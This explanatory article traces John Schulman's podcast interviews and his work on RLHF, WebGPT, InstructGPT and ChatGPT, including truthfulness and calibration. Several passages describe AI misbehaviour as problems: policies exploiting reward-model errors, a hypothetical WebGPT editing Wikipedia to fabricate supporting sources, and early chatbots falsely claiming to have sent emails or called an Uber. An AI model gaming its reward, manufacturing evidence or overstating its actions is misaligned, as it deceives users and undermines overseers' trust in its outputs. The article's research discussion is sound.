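# John Schulman's podcast interviews before 2024: TalkRL, The Robot Brains and Manifold

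## Why did Schulman move from games and robots to language models?

John Schulman is an American AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in December 2015, while he was finishing a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley under the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. He became known for two algorithms for training software by trial and error, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) and its simpler successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017), and later led the OpenAI team whose work became ChatGPT. In August 2024 he left for the rival lab Anthropic, where he stayed about six months. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, reported his next move, to a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, introduced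 him in September 2026 as chief scientist of that company, Thinking Machines Lab.

Three long podcast interviews from before 2024 show Schulman's thinking at different points on this path. The earliest was on Manifold, a general ideas podcast that the physicist Hsu hosted with Corey Washington. Hsu (2019) announced it on his blog in *Manifold Episode #16*. Schulman then spoke to TalkRL, a specialist podcast for people who work on trial-and-error learning. That interview is dated 18 October 2022 in an online episode list, *Explore every episode of the podcast TalkRL*, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Abbeel, his old supervisor, interviewed him in The Robot Brains Podcast's *John Schulman of OpenAI on ChatGPT* (2023).

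| Podcast | Date | Host | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold | 8 August 2019 | Steve Hsu and Corey Washington | 1 h 8 min |
| TalkRL | 18 October 2022 | Robin Ranjit Singh Chauhan | 44 min |
| The Robot Brains Podcast | 3 August 2023 | Pieter Abbeel | 42 min |

Full transcripts of the 2019 and 2022 conversations are public, though the 2022 transcript is machine-generated and garbles names ("GBD3" for GPT-3). The only public text for the 2023 episode appears to be a one-sentence description, which gives the subject as the invention, capabilities and limitations of ChatGPT.

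### Two ways to train a system

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. For example, a program can learn chess by playing against itself, without being shown the right moves. A rule called the reward function scores each finished game, say 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program's policy is how it chooses a move in any position, and training shifts the policy towards moves that tended to precede wins. PPO is one method for doing this. It limits how much each update can change the policy, so that a lucky batch of games does not ruin what the program already does well.

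A second program might have no opponent and instead learn to predict the next move in the written records of millions of human games. Pre-training a language model works the same way, except that the model predicts the next piece of text. The second program will learn a lot about chess, but nothing in its training rewards winning. In a game between two beginners, the most likely next move may well be a blunder, in which case the blunder is the correct prediction.

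Pre-training trains a policy π to maximize the sum of log π(next item | items so far) over a fixed record that people have written. RL trains π to maximize its average reward over games that π itself plays. The RL program therefore has to generate its own experience, and may need a lot of it.

### From knots to video games

Schulman studied physics at Caltech, then went to Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience. He said on Manifold that he chose Abbeel's group on a whim for his last lab rotation. Within a few months he had transferred to computer science. In an April 2023 interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, he said he had been attracted by Abbeel's work on helicopter control and towel-folding robots.

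One of his own early projects was to get a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, to tie knots. The goal was surgical suturing, but the group had no surgical robot, so it used the PR2. After a few such projects, he began to doubt the whole approach. He told Manke that the methods were not robust enough because each demonstration took so much engineering of its own. Around then, other researchers were getting good results in computer vision with deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. He asked himself how to apply deep learning to robots and settled on reinforcement learning.

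So his first change of direction, years before he moved to language models, was similar to the later one. He gave up a method that depended on hand-built parts for one that learned from data. In 2019 he described the same change in computer vision, where researchers had developed ideas from geometry and the study of the visual system, and neural networks with almost none of that knowledge then outperformed all the methods based on it.

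As his doctorate ended, Schulman considered joining or starting a robotics company. Instead he joined the group forming OpenAI, some of whom he knew through Berkeley friends and early meetings on AI safety.

### What the Dota system could not do

By August 2019 Schulman co-led OpenAI's RL team, which used games and virtual worlds as its test bed. Its best-known result was a system that played Dota, a fantasy video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Schulman told Manifold that a single neural network controlled all five heroes, so they didn't need to communicate. The network received the positions of all visible units through a software interface rather than from screen images. It began with random actions and learned by playing against itself. The team handcrafted as little strategy as it could because, in his view, handcrafting often stops a system from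 finding the best way to do something.

The system beat the world champions in a live match. OpenAI then let anyone sign up to play it, and thousands did. Some very skilled and persistent players found weaknesses and worked out how to amplify them until they won.

Schulman did not find this surprising. The system had only played itself, and an exploit can depend on a long chain of actions that never comes up in self-play. He was more bothered that the system could not learn from the defeat. A person who loses to a trick stops falling for it, perhaps after one game. The Dota system had trained on what he guessed was thousands of hours of play, or maybe hundreds of thousands, and no update from a single match could be large enough to fix the weakness.

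This weakness is called poor sample efficiency, meaning that the system needs too much experience for what it learns. Schulman called it one of the big weaknesses of existing AI and made it the centre of his own research. Gathering more experience in a simulator only takes more computer time, but a physical robot that has to fall a hundred times before it can walk will probably break first. He also gave the hosts the example of someone who leaves a glass at the edge of a table. The glass later gets knocked off, and the person concludes from that one accident not to leave glasses there. To learn this, an AI system would have to compress a stretch of time into a short description, then work out what would have happened otherwise. Schulman could not see how existing frameworks could be used to do this, though he added that a simple idea sometimes solves problems of this sort.

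He also thought robotics was hard because the physical world does not scale. Somebody has to build each robot and deal with its surroundings. He said this in a discussion of armed robots and found it somewhat reassuring, because he worried more about software that could copy itself across the internet.

When Hsu asked what the most exciting development of the next ten years would be, Schulman said he hoped for an RL system that could master a video game it had never seen as quickly as a person does. He granted that this was a toy problem but thought the ability would open up many real uses, and he singled out a really good personal assistant. So in 2019 he expected the useful assistant to come from fast trial-and-error learning.

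### GPT-2 from the outside

The hosts were at least as interested in GPT-2, another OpenAI project, released earlier that year. It was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), trained to predict the next word of text gathered from the web. Given an opening, it could write passable paragraphs in the same style. It could also answer some questions, though it hadn't been trained specifically to do so.

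Schulman said he was not working on language, and he had to guess at the size of GPT-2's training set. Still, he told Manifold that the result "updated me a lot". He now thought there was hardly any limit to what the right type of network could compute if it trained on the right data. He could not name a set of tasks that would stay out of reach if the model kept improving. He said GPT-2 had also reinforced OpenAI's existing love of scaling things up and changed people's sense of which problems were solvable soon.

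Schulman's explanation for why GPT-2 worked was that it learned to predict every bit of the data it received, whereas an image classifier learns to predict only a label for each picture. He said that predicting everything probably wastes some of a network's capacity on details that do not matter, but that a big enough network can absorb both the useless and the useful information.

Schulman had just described how GPT-2 picked up broad abilities without any trial and error, yet what he most hoped for over the next ten years was still faster trial and error. I wouldn't call that inconsistent, because GPT-2 predicted text and pursued no goal, while he studied agents that act. But it does mean that GPT-2 changed his beliefs some time before it led him to change his work.

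### "Where does the reward function come from?"

Schulman moved to language models after OpenAI released GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, in 2020. When Chauhan asked him why on TalkRL, he said GPT-3's intelligence had blown him away and that he saw making language models useful as the next frontier. He began working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of human judgments instead of a hand-written rule.

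Schulman's case starts with the reward function, which every RL algorithm needs. In a benchmark, the researcher writes one in code, which is easy when the task is a game with a score. That doesn't work outside a simulator, since no short program can tell whether, for example, an explanation of a tax rule was clear and correct. So for real tasks, he argued, people have to look at what the system did and decide whether it was good. Defining the reward then becomes a separate research problem, which better scores on RL benchmarks don't solve and which gets harder as the tasks get harder to judge.

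Human judges also create difficulties that a coded reward does not. Researchers must keep collecting new judgments as training goes on, and must think carefully about how to explain the task to the judges. Schulman, who invented PPO, said that the quality of these data often matters more than the details of the algorithm. He was not very worried about random disagreement among judges, because a large noisy data set can be as good as a small clean one. He was more worried about biases that most judges share, because collecting more data does not remove them. For instance, people often prefer longer answers, so a model trained on their preferences becomes long-winded unless researchers instruct judges to reward brevity.

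Schulman also saw a big opportunity in the language models themselves, since a better training objective could improve them a lot. He told TalkRL that they were very smart but hard to get to do anything useful, in large part because they were "just trying to imitate the training corpus." A question given to a raw model doesn't indicate that the user wants the best possible answer, and the text could call for a joke or a riddle instead. As with the beginner's blunder in the chess example, the model may well contain the knowledge for a good reply, but its training objective asks only for a likely one.

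His 2023 account to Manke gives his colleagues a larger part in the move. OpenAI's safety team had already tried RL from human preferences on Atari games and simulated robots, in a paper whose first author was Paul Christiano, and had gone on to use it with language models that summarise text. That was around the time GPT-3 finished training, and Schulman decided to "jump on the bandwagon". The two accounts are broadly consistent, since colleagues had developed the technique on games and simulated robots, his own field, before applying it to language. He doesn't say in either account that he left robotics because it was difficult. That may have played a part, given what he said in 2019, but the reasons he gives are all about what attracted him to language models.

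### What happened to the old problem

Schulman kept believing in RL when he changed fields. On TalkRL he called it an almost essential component of training artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task. He thought pre-training was a sensible way to absorb the knowledge in internet text, but that RL was more or less the only framework for optimising a system's behaviour towards a chosen goal. That last claim may be a little strong. Later in the same conversation he acknowledged that methods like the decision transformer, which tries to turn RL into ordinary prediction, sometimes do better than RL and sometimes worse, though they had done worse on the problems where he and his colleagues had tested them.

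Between 2019 and 2022, the main obstacle Schulman named changed from how slowly agents learn to how to specify what they should learn. He already knew about the second problem in 2019. When asked on Manifold what AI safety meant, he said that optimising for something that seems reasonable can produce something one does not want. By 2022, this problem was part of his daily work, which included details such as the wording of instructions for human judges.

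Slow learning mattered less by then because pre-training had already taught the model most of what it needed. RLHF starts from a model that already writes fluent text, rather than from random actions as the Dota system did, so the updates to the policy can be fairly small. Each episode is also a single step, in which the model answers a question and the answer gets a score, so nobody has to work out which of several thousand moves led to a win.

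Schulman did not think this had solved sample efficiency. He still singled out MuZero and EfficientZero, two game-playing systems, for how much they learned from limited experience. He told TalkRL that the simple recipe would not suit long conversations where the reward comes only at the end, or real-world systems that are hard to simulate. Those cases would probably need something like a Q-function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from each possible action. He had not yet come across a language problem that required one, but expected to have to explore the question soon.

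## How did WebGPT work, and how did it lead to ChatGPT?

Before ChatGPT, Schulman was one of four joint leaders of WebGPT, a project that trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes the system in detail. Schulman told TalkRL that the team hoped citations would help make answers truthful, and that it also wanted to see whether a language model could become an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. The second aim could easily have failed, because the web has many essays and chats for a model to imitate but few records of people working through a process step by step.

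### One question from start to finish

Nakano and colleagues use the example question of how to train the neighbourhood's crows to bring gifts. The model receives a text summary instead of a browser window. The summary contains the question, the quotes the model has saved, its past actions, part of the current web page and the number of actions left. The model must reply with one command from a short list.

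1. **Search.** The model writes a search command with the query "how to train crows to bring you gifts". The software sends this to Bing and returns the results as text.
2. **Click.** The model gives the number of a link, here to a page called "Gifts From Crows".
3. **Scroll or find.** If the useful part is further down, the model can scroll or jump to a phrase.
4. **Quote.** The model copies out a passage, which claims that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans. The software saves it with the page's title and domain.
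5. **Go back and continue.** After a search, a click, a quote and a step back, the model has 96 of its 100 actions left and is looking at the search results again.
6. **End browsing.** The model issues a command to stop, unless it first runs out of actions or room for quotes.
7. **Answer.** The model now sees only the question and its saved quotes, and writes an answer that cites them.

The model had no memory between steps except the summary. It wrote both its commands and its answer as ordinary text, and the team treated the whole sequence as a single RL episode. To stop the model from copying, the software removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer.

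The software also reduced every page to text, so WebGPT could read articles but could not use sites that depend on scripts or images. World of Bits, an early OpenAI project, had tried to control a browser from raw pixels, without success. In 2024, Schulman told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that he expected models to soon use ordinary websites by sight, once their vision improved a bit.

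### The training pipeline

GPT-3 could not use this browser at first because it had not been trained on its commands. So contractors used the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, spending about 15 minutes on each. Over 90% of the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In behaviour cloning, the first stage of training, the model learned to predict the contractors' next action.

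A model that only copies its demonstrators is unlikely to get much better than they are. To go further, the team showed contractors two answers to the same question and asked which was better. It then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. The reward model reads a question and a cited answer and outputs a score, r. Only the difference between two scores matters. The predicted probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B is sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training tries to make this loss small:

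−log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_other)

Suppose the reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. If the contractor prefers the first, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the contractor prefers the second, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with an adjustment nearly three times as large. A tie counts as half a preference for each answer.

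In the next stage, RL, the model answered more questions, the reward model scored each finished answer, and PPO adjusted the policy to raise the scores. The team subtracted a penalty that grew as the policy drifted away from the cloned model. To get more out of each episode, the team had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotes after it had browsed and answered once, which roughly halved the experience that training needed.

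Schulman described the last two stages as a loop. After a little RL, the policy starts to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its answers no longer resemble those the reward model was trained on. Researchers then collect comparisons of the new answers, refit the reward model and run RL again.

Best-of-n sampling can replace RL altogether. The model answers the same question n times and the reward model picks the answer with the highest score. This needs no further training, but each question takes n times as much computing.

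### Best-of-n beat PPO

The best WebGPT model had 175 billion parameters and used best-of-n, picking the best of 64 answers, with no RL. People preferred its answers to the plain cloned model's 68% of the time, and the RL-trained model's answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time. Under the sigmoid formula, these rates correspond to score gains of roughly 0.75 and 0.32. By this measure, picking the best of 64 answers helped more than twice as much as PPO, Schulman's own algorithm. Adding RL to best-of-64 brought little further improvement.

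Nakano and colleagues offer possible reasons. A model with 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model can score the results in hindsight. RL also needs careful tuning, unlike best-of-n. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from cloned and best-of-n models, so RL may have exploited its errors more easily. If that was the main reason, more rounds of Schulman's loop, with fresh comparisons of RL answers, might have narrowed the gap.

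The team then compared answers from the 175-billion-parameter, best-of-64 model with answers written by people. Contractors preferred the model's answers 56% of the time over those the human demonstrators had written using the same browser, and 69% of the time over the top-voted Reddit answers. Both figures count a tie as half a win.

The 56% is the more informative result, even though the margin is narrow. WebGPT and the demonstrators had the same tools, wrote in a similar style and gave references, and a model that merely imitated the demonstrators should not win much more than half the time. The comparison with Reddit answers was less even. The team removed WebGPT's citations and hired new contractors with only brief instructions, but the two kinds of answer still differed in style. Many ELI5 questions also attract only a few low-effort replies. The judgments were also noisy, since two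 contractors who compared the same pair of answers agreed only 73% of the time.

Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the policy's score by about 0.13, compared with roughly 0.09 for doubling its parameters.

### Half an hour for one bit

Schulman told TalkRL that a contractor might spend half an hour on a comparison, from which the team used only one bit of information, namely which answer was better. Nakano and colleagues put the average at about ten minutes. At that rate, the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons took about 3,600 hours. The verdicts would all fit in less than five kilobytes.

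The contractors also rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well each claim was supported and compared the answers for coherence. The team tried training the reward model to predict some of these extra ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on new comparisons. The team also ended up ignoring the difference between "better" and "much better".

Schulman found this frustrating. He said the one-bit method "seems kind of dumb" but had so far proved hard to beat. Chauhan, the host, wondered whether there were too few extra ratings to learn from. That may be partly why, because for most of the project, contractors could skip everything except the final verdict on 90% of their tasks.

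Schulman thought it should be possible to do better, perhaps by having people write critiques or edit the answers. The instruction manuals were also getting unwieldy as the team added advice for more situations. He liked the approach of Sparrow, a DeepMind system whose raters looked at one aspect of a response at a time. DeepMind trained a separate reward model for each rule, then combined them.

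A one-bit preference also doesn't record the reason for the choice, so it's hard to tell whether an answer was better or just longer. WebGPT's instructions may have added to the bias towards length that Schulman had noticed, because they ranked additional helpful information third among five criteria and irrelevant information last. An answer would therefore usually lose little by including padding that its sources supported.

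The reward model's own mistakes are a different problem, because RL in effect searches for them. If a reward model slightly overrates answers with many citations, this does little harm when it scores ordinary answers, but a policy trained against it will learn to cite more and more. Schulman said the policy eventually finds adversarial examples, meaning answers that score highly because the reward model overrates them. He considered this worse than the usual trouble models have with unfamiliar inputs, because training targets the errors.

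Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because it can only choose among answers that the cloned model writes. Researchers measure how far a policy has moved using KL divergence, in units called nats. Picking the best of n answers moves the distribution of answers by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 nats for n = 64. The 175-billion-parameter RL policy had moved about 12 nats when the team stopped training it.

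Nakano and colleagues also considered how a model might exploit live web access. If WebGPT had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. RL would probably have reinforced this behavior if the model had ever stumbled on it. The researchers judged the actual risk very low because WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links. But they argued that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise with the models' capabilities, even during training.

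### InstructGPT

WebGPT applied the pipeline to one kind of task, while InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, applied it to anything a user could put into an instruction, such as summarising a text or suggesting names for a company that sells widgets. Schulman said on TalkRL that he was not a core contributor to InstructGPT but had helped with the RL infrastructure and some of the training details.

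The first data came from contractors. Later, OpenAI added prompts that people had typed into the playground, a page on its website for trying out the models. A notice on the page warned users of this. The trained models could also follow instructions in other languages, including fairly rare ones, even when the instruction data contained no examples in those languages. Schulman attributed this to pre-training.

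He said people vastly preferred the result to the raw model, and that it was something like "as good as a model that's a hundred times bigger." This was a rough figure for how much people liked the answers to realistic prompts, many of which contained instructions, which raw models follow very badly. It doesn't mean a small model gained the knowledge of one a hundred times its size.

### From answering questions to chatting

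Schulman discussed the invention of ChatGPT with Abbeel on The Robot Brains Podcast in 2023, but his most detailed account in print is the one he gave Patel a year later. He told Patel that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT. People who ask a question usually want to ask another, he said, and the system sometimes needs to check what they meant, so after the first version of WebGPT it was clear that the next one should be conversational.

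Google had already built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman thought people used them more for fun, with the model playing a character. His team wanted a functional assistant and built one on GPT-3.5, which had finished training at the beginning of 2022. They soon found that the model was good at helping with code. The assistant could browse the web at first, but the team later put less emphasis on this feature because the model already knew so much. Browsing, WebGPT's most distinctive ability, therefore had little to do with ChatGPT's success.

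OpenAI's main RL effort still went into instruction-following models rather than this project. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the first versions that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions impressed everyone, although they often hallucinated and sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". Schulman recalled that people forgot about chat for a while. His team kept working on it and eventually mixed the instruction and chat data to combine their strengths.

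Chat had an advantage in training as well as in use. Raters for the instruction models had to judge whether the model had completed a text helpfully, and Schulman thought this task confused both them and the model. Most people have an idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so raters found chat easier to judge and the model developed a more consistent personality.

It also became less likely to claim abilities it lacked. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber when they could do neither. Schulman remembered fixing this with only about 30 examples of the model explaining that it lacked some ability. The fix also worked for many abilities that the examples did not mention.

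On TalkRL, Schulman expected long conversations to need different RL methods if the reward came only at the end. ChatGPT seems to have avoided this problem. He told Manke in April 2023 that OpenAI trained its models to produce a single message that a human reader would approve of. So each reply could get its own score, as a WebGPT answer did.

His colleagues put more weight on InstructGPT. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history (Heaven, 2023), the OpenAI scientist Liam Fedus said that ChatGPT started from the same language model as InstructGPT and used a similar method, with some conversational data added. This fits Schulman's account of the mixed data sets, though it gives WebGPT a smaller role. In Schulman's account, WebGPT's clearest contribution was to show the team that question answering belonged in a conversation.

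### A release with low expectations

Between 30 and 40 friends and family members tested the chat model before its release. Schulman told Manke that they basically liked it but nobody raved about it. People inside OpenAI found it unexciting next to the much stronger GPT-4. He told Heaven that the biggest worry was the model's tendency to make things up. In limited tests, it seemed a bit more factual and safer than models already available, and the team decided that this was good enough.

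OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to a report that Willison (2023) quoted, some employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. Schulman had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but not one this large. He also said he had underestimated how much people would probe the model's politics, and that better choices in collecting the training data could have reduced the problem.

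Schulman attributed ChatGPT's success to its ease of use rather than to greater raw ability. He told Heaven that it barely differed from the earlier models on standard benchmarks, but it was better at inferring what people wanted, and they could correct it by going back and forth. He told Manke that it may also have made things up just rarely enough to cross a threshold, and that users taught each other what to do with it.

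Patel asked whether an outsider could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Schulman thought someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but not with a single round of training on human-written text. Even when such text is excellent, a model may be unable to reproduce it. The outsider would have needed several rounds, either of RL or of training on the model's own answers, edited by people.

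## How did he think a language model could be made truthful?

In 2022, Schulman told TalkRL that language models' tendency to make things up was one of the biggest research questions in the field. He said the models knew "a vastly superhuman amount" but could still produce plausible nonsense if the prompt was badly chosen. He expected the problem to be hard to fix completely. Truthfulness was already one of the criteria for InstructGPT, and Chauhan wondered how a model could learn from examples to write true statements when it could not check them against the outside world.

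### Imitating the best writer on the internet

Schulman's answer began with pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate the internet's fiction, technical literature, jokes and forum posts. He called the resulting model an ensemble of everyone who wrote this material. Given a prompt, it must do something like work out who wrote it and then continue in that style. A prompt that looks like a post on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum about risky stock trades, will get a very different continuation from one that looks like a New York Times article.

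So a false answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the true one. If someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the question looks like the start of a forum thread, the most likely reply may be the folk belief that it does, even if the same model would answer correctly in the style of a medical textbook.

Fine-tuning can narrow this range of styles to the best one in the training data. What counts as best depends on the instructions to the raters, and Schulman expected OpenAI's instructions to produce something safe, uncontroversial and "a bit corporate". Chauhan suggested that InstructGPT was being steered towards the more truthful corners of the internet. Schulman thought this picture was good, if slightly simplistic, and that a model should at least be able to imitate the most truthful corner.

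However, style is an imperfect guide to truth. Careful writers make mistakes, and a model that has learned only to sound like them will sound careful even when it is wrong.

### A reason to keep track of truth

Schulman suspected that pre-training also teaches a model to judge whether the statements in a prompt are true, because this helps it predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out how this could happen. They started from the idea that false statements cluster. In a collection of news articles, annotators had labelled about 2% of event mentions as definitely false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

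They then trained a tiny language model on sequences such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both answers were correct in some sequences and random in the rest. A model that uses the first fact to identify the kind of sequence can predict the second answer better, by up to one bit of information. The network first memorised the facts. Over a longer period, it also developed an internal signal that separated true sequences from false ones and that a simple classifier could read. Similarly, false statements early in a prompt influenced the later predictions of larger pre-trained models.

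This supports Schulman's guess, but "true" in the experiment means whatever answer usually follows a subject in the training data, so a very common misconception would count as true. The signal also helps the model imitate unreliable authors, since a falsehood in the prompt makes the model less confident in the correct answer to the next question.

Schulman thought RL had more potential here because it could train a model to try to output something truthful instead of imitating a style. But he said it would be hard to tell whether the model was really trying to be truthful. A model that aims at the truth will behave the same as one that aims at what raters believe, as long as the raters are right.

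### Eighty per cent sure

Chauhan also asked whether these models could say when they didn't know something. Schulman answered "sort of". InstructGPT could recognise questions at the core of its knowledge, and OpenAI had trained it to admit ignorance of current events. But InstructGPT had trouble with questions at the edge of what it knew.

He was still fairly optimistic, because pre-training strongly encourages calibration. If a calibrated model gives 80% probability to each of many predictions, about 80% of them turn out right. To see why training has this effect, suppose there are two possible next words and the model gives 80% to one that is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.78. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.67, so training pushes the model toward 60%.

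This argument applies to one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Schulman pointed out that it might not extend to whole statements. A model asked for the capital of France could begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", and the probability of "It's" does not indicate which city will follow. He still thought that models "definitely have the information" to be calibrated about longer answers. He saw practical difficulties in getting a model to express uncertainty about as well as a person does, but he did not think the problem was insurmountable.

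He cited two papers from 2022. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues, found that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions and could evaluate their own answers, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). The multiple-choice result doesn't close Schulman's gap, because the whole answer is a single letter, but the self-evaluation result comes closer. For *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton (a co-author of WebGPT) and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state how confident it was in its answers to arithmetic questions.

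In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested the gap directly. They asked a model the same question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 35 answers meant Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. They ran more than 650 such evaluations on trivia and maths questions, using models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the raw models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

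Their explanation extends Schulman's. Pre-training removes errors that are easy to fix, and overconfidence about a whole answer is easy to fix if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, which answers it is likely to give. A model usually can't do this on maths problems that need step-by-step reasoning. Raw models that reasoned through such problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different one.

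Further training often made the models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral 7B. The raw version and a version trained on demonstrations were fairly well calibrated, but a third, which was also trained on preference comparisons, was much worse. OpenAI had seen something similar in GPT-4, whose answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before RL and less so afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a chart showing this. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), the evidence consistently shows that raw models are better calibrated than instruction-tuned ones.

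Schulman was therefore largely right that raw models have the information. But the type of training he hoped would make models aim at the truth tends to make their confidence less reliable. The cause may be the reward more than RL itself. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes an RL method that samples several answers to each question and rewards the model for correct answers, and for consistency mainly when the answers are correct.

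### What to store and what to look up

Schulman told TalkRL that he wouldn't take either extreme position on how much a language model should know. Some researchers wanted very small models that knew little besides language and looked up everything else, while others wanted models that knew everything.

He argued against relying on a tiny model with retrieval, because factual knowledge is hard to separate from understanding. People look up many things, but someone who works in a particular field needs to know a lot of facts to recall and combine them quickly. Language models had also become better at reasoning as they grew and absorbed more facts, and he had not seen a tiny model succeed by relying on retrieval. But he didn't want to pack all human knowledge into a neural network, and he thought retrieval would be useful at least for current events.

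WebGPT began with trivia questions, and web search improved the model's accuracy on them fairly easily. Long answers to the ELI5 questions were harder to judge, because the questions ranged over science, history and current events, and the raters often knew nothing about the subject. Citations let them check whether a source supported a claim, without having to work out where the model might have got it. Schulman thought citations were valuable in training as well as to users, because raters could then give good feedback on subjects they had never studied.

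Nakano and colleagues also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The best model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. This was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Another 21% were true but uninformative, including replies such as "I have no comment" and some blank answers. The team had cut answers to 50 tokens, which accidentally left about 3% of WebGPT's answers empty.

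Larger versions of WebGPT gave more answers that were both true and informative, but larger versions of GPT-3 did not. This fits the ensemble picture, since a bigger raw model may be better at imitating people who believe the misconception.

A citation shows that a source supports a claim, but the claim may still be false. For example, a rater can confirm that WebGPT's source on crows calls them and their relatives the only animals known to give gifts to humans, but cats sometimes leave mice on their owners' doormats, which might also count as gifts. Schulman did specify citations to *trusted* sources, but someone then has to decide which sources to trust. A model rewarded for well-supported answers may also learn to pick the sources that suit its answer.

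Search doesn't help with every kind of error either. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". There is one, but in ten trials a leading model answered two or three. They also point out that when a search finds nothing useful, a model may still have an incentive to guess.

### How correct answers can teach guessing

Schulman expanded on this in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he said that some hallucinations come from completing a pattern, as when a model accepts a false premise or continues its own earlier mistake. Others are wrong guesses, which he argued behaviour cloning can encourage even when every demonstration is correct.

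He pictured a pre-trained model as storing a graph of facts. Fine-tuning on a small data set adds few facts to this graph and mostly teaches the model how to use it. Suppose a demonstration gives "sci-fi" as the genre of Star Wars. If the graph already contains this fact, the model learns to answer from the graph. Suppose another demonstration gives "Solo" as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the graph lacks that fact, the model learns to produce a plausible title with no stored fact to support it.

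The people who write demonstrations can't see which facts a model has learned, so they can't easily avoid this. The same problem arises when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's answers, and Schulman predicted that such models would hallucinate more. Goldberg (2023) added in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a written version of the argument, that the small model may also learn to say "I don't know" when it knows the answer but ChatGPT didn't.

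Goldberg's readers raised two good objections. The first was that if fine-tuning updates the whole network, it might just teach the model the missing fact. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on new facts at first reduced hallucination but later increased it. So a model can learn new facts this way, but it may also learn to guess. The second objection was that in the InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, the models trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than both the raw models and the RL-trained ones. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the paper measured hallucination on tasks such as summarising, where the model should take its facts from a supplied text, whereas Schulman's argument is about facts the model has to recall.

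Schulman's remedy combined demonstrations with RL. Demonstrations can show a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, and RL can then teach it when to do so. The demonstrations have to come first because, as Goldberg noted, a model that never says "I don't know" can never be rewarded for saying it.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Suppose a correct answer scores +1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, so answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when p is above 75%. If a wrong answer scored 0 instead, guessing would score better on average whenever the model had any chance of being right.

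| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering, no penalty | Expected score for answering, −3 if wrong | Better choice with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | "I don't know" |
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 | "I don't know" |

The model can follow this rule only if it has some internal estimate of p, so Schulman's plan depends heavily on calibration. Goldberg suggested a similar reward but warned that it is hard to get right, because a model may learn to say "I don't know" too often.

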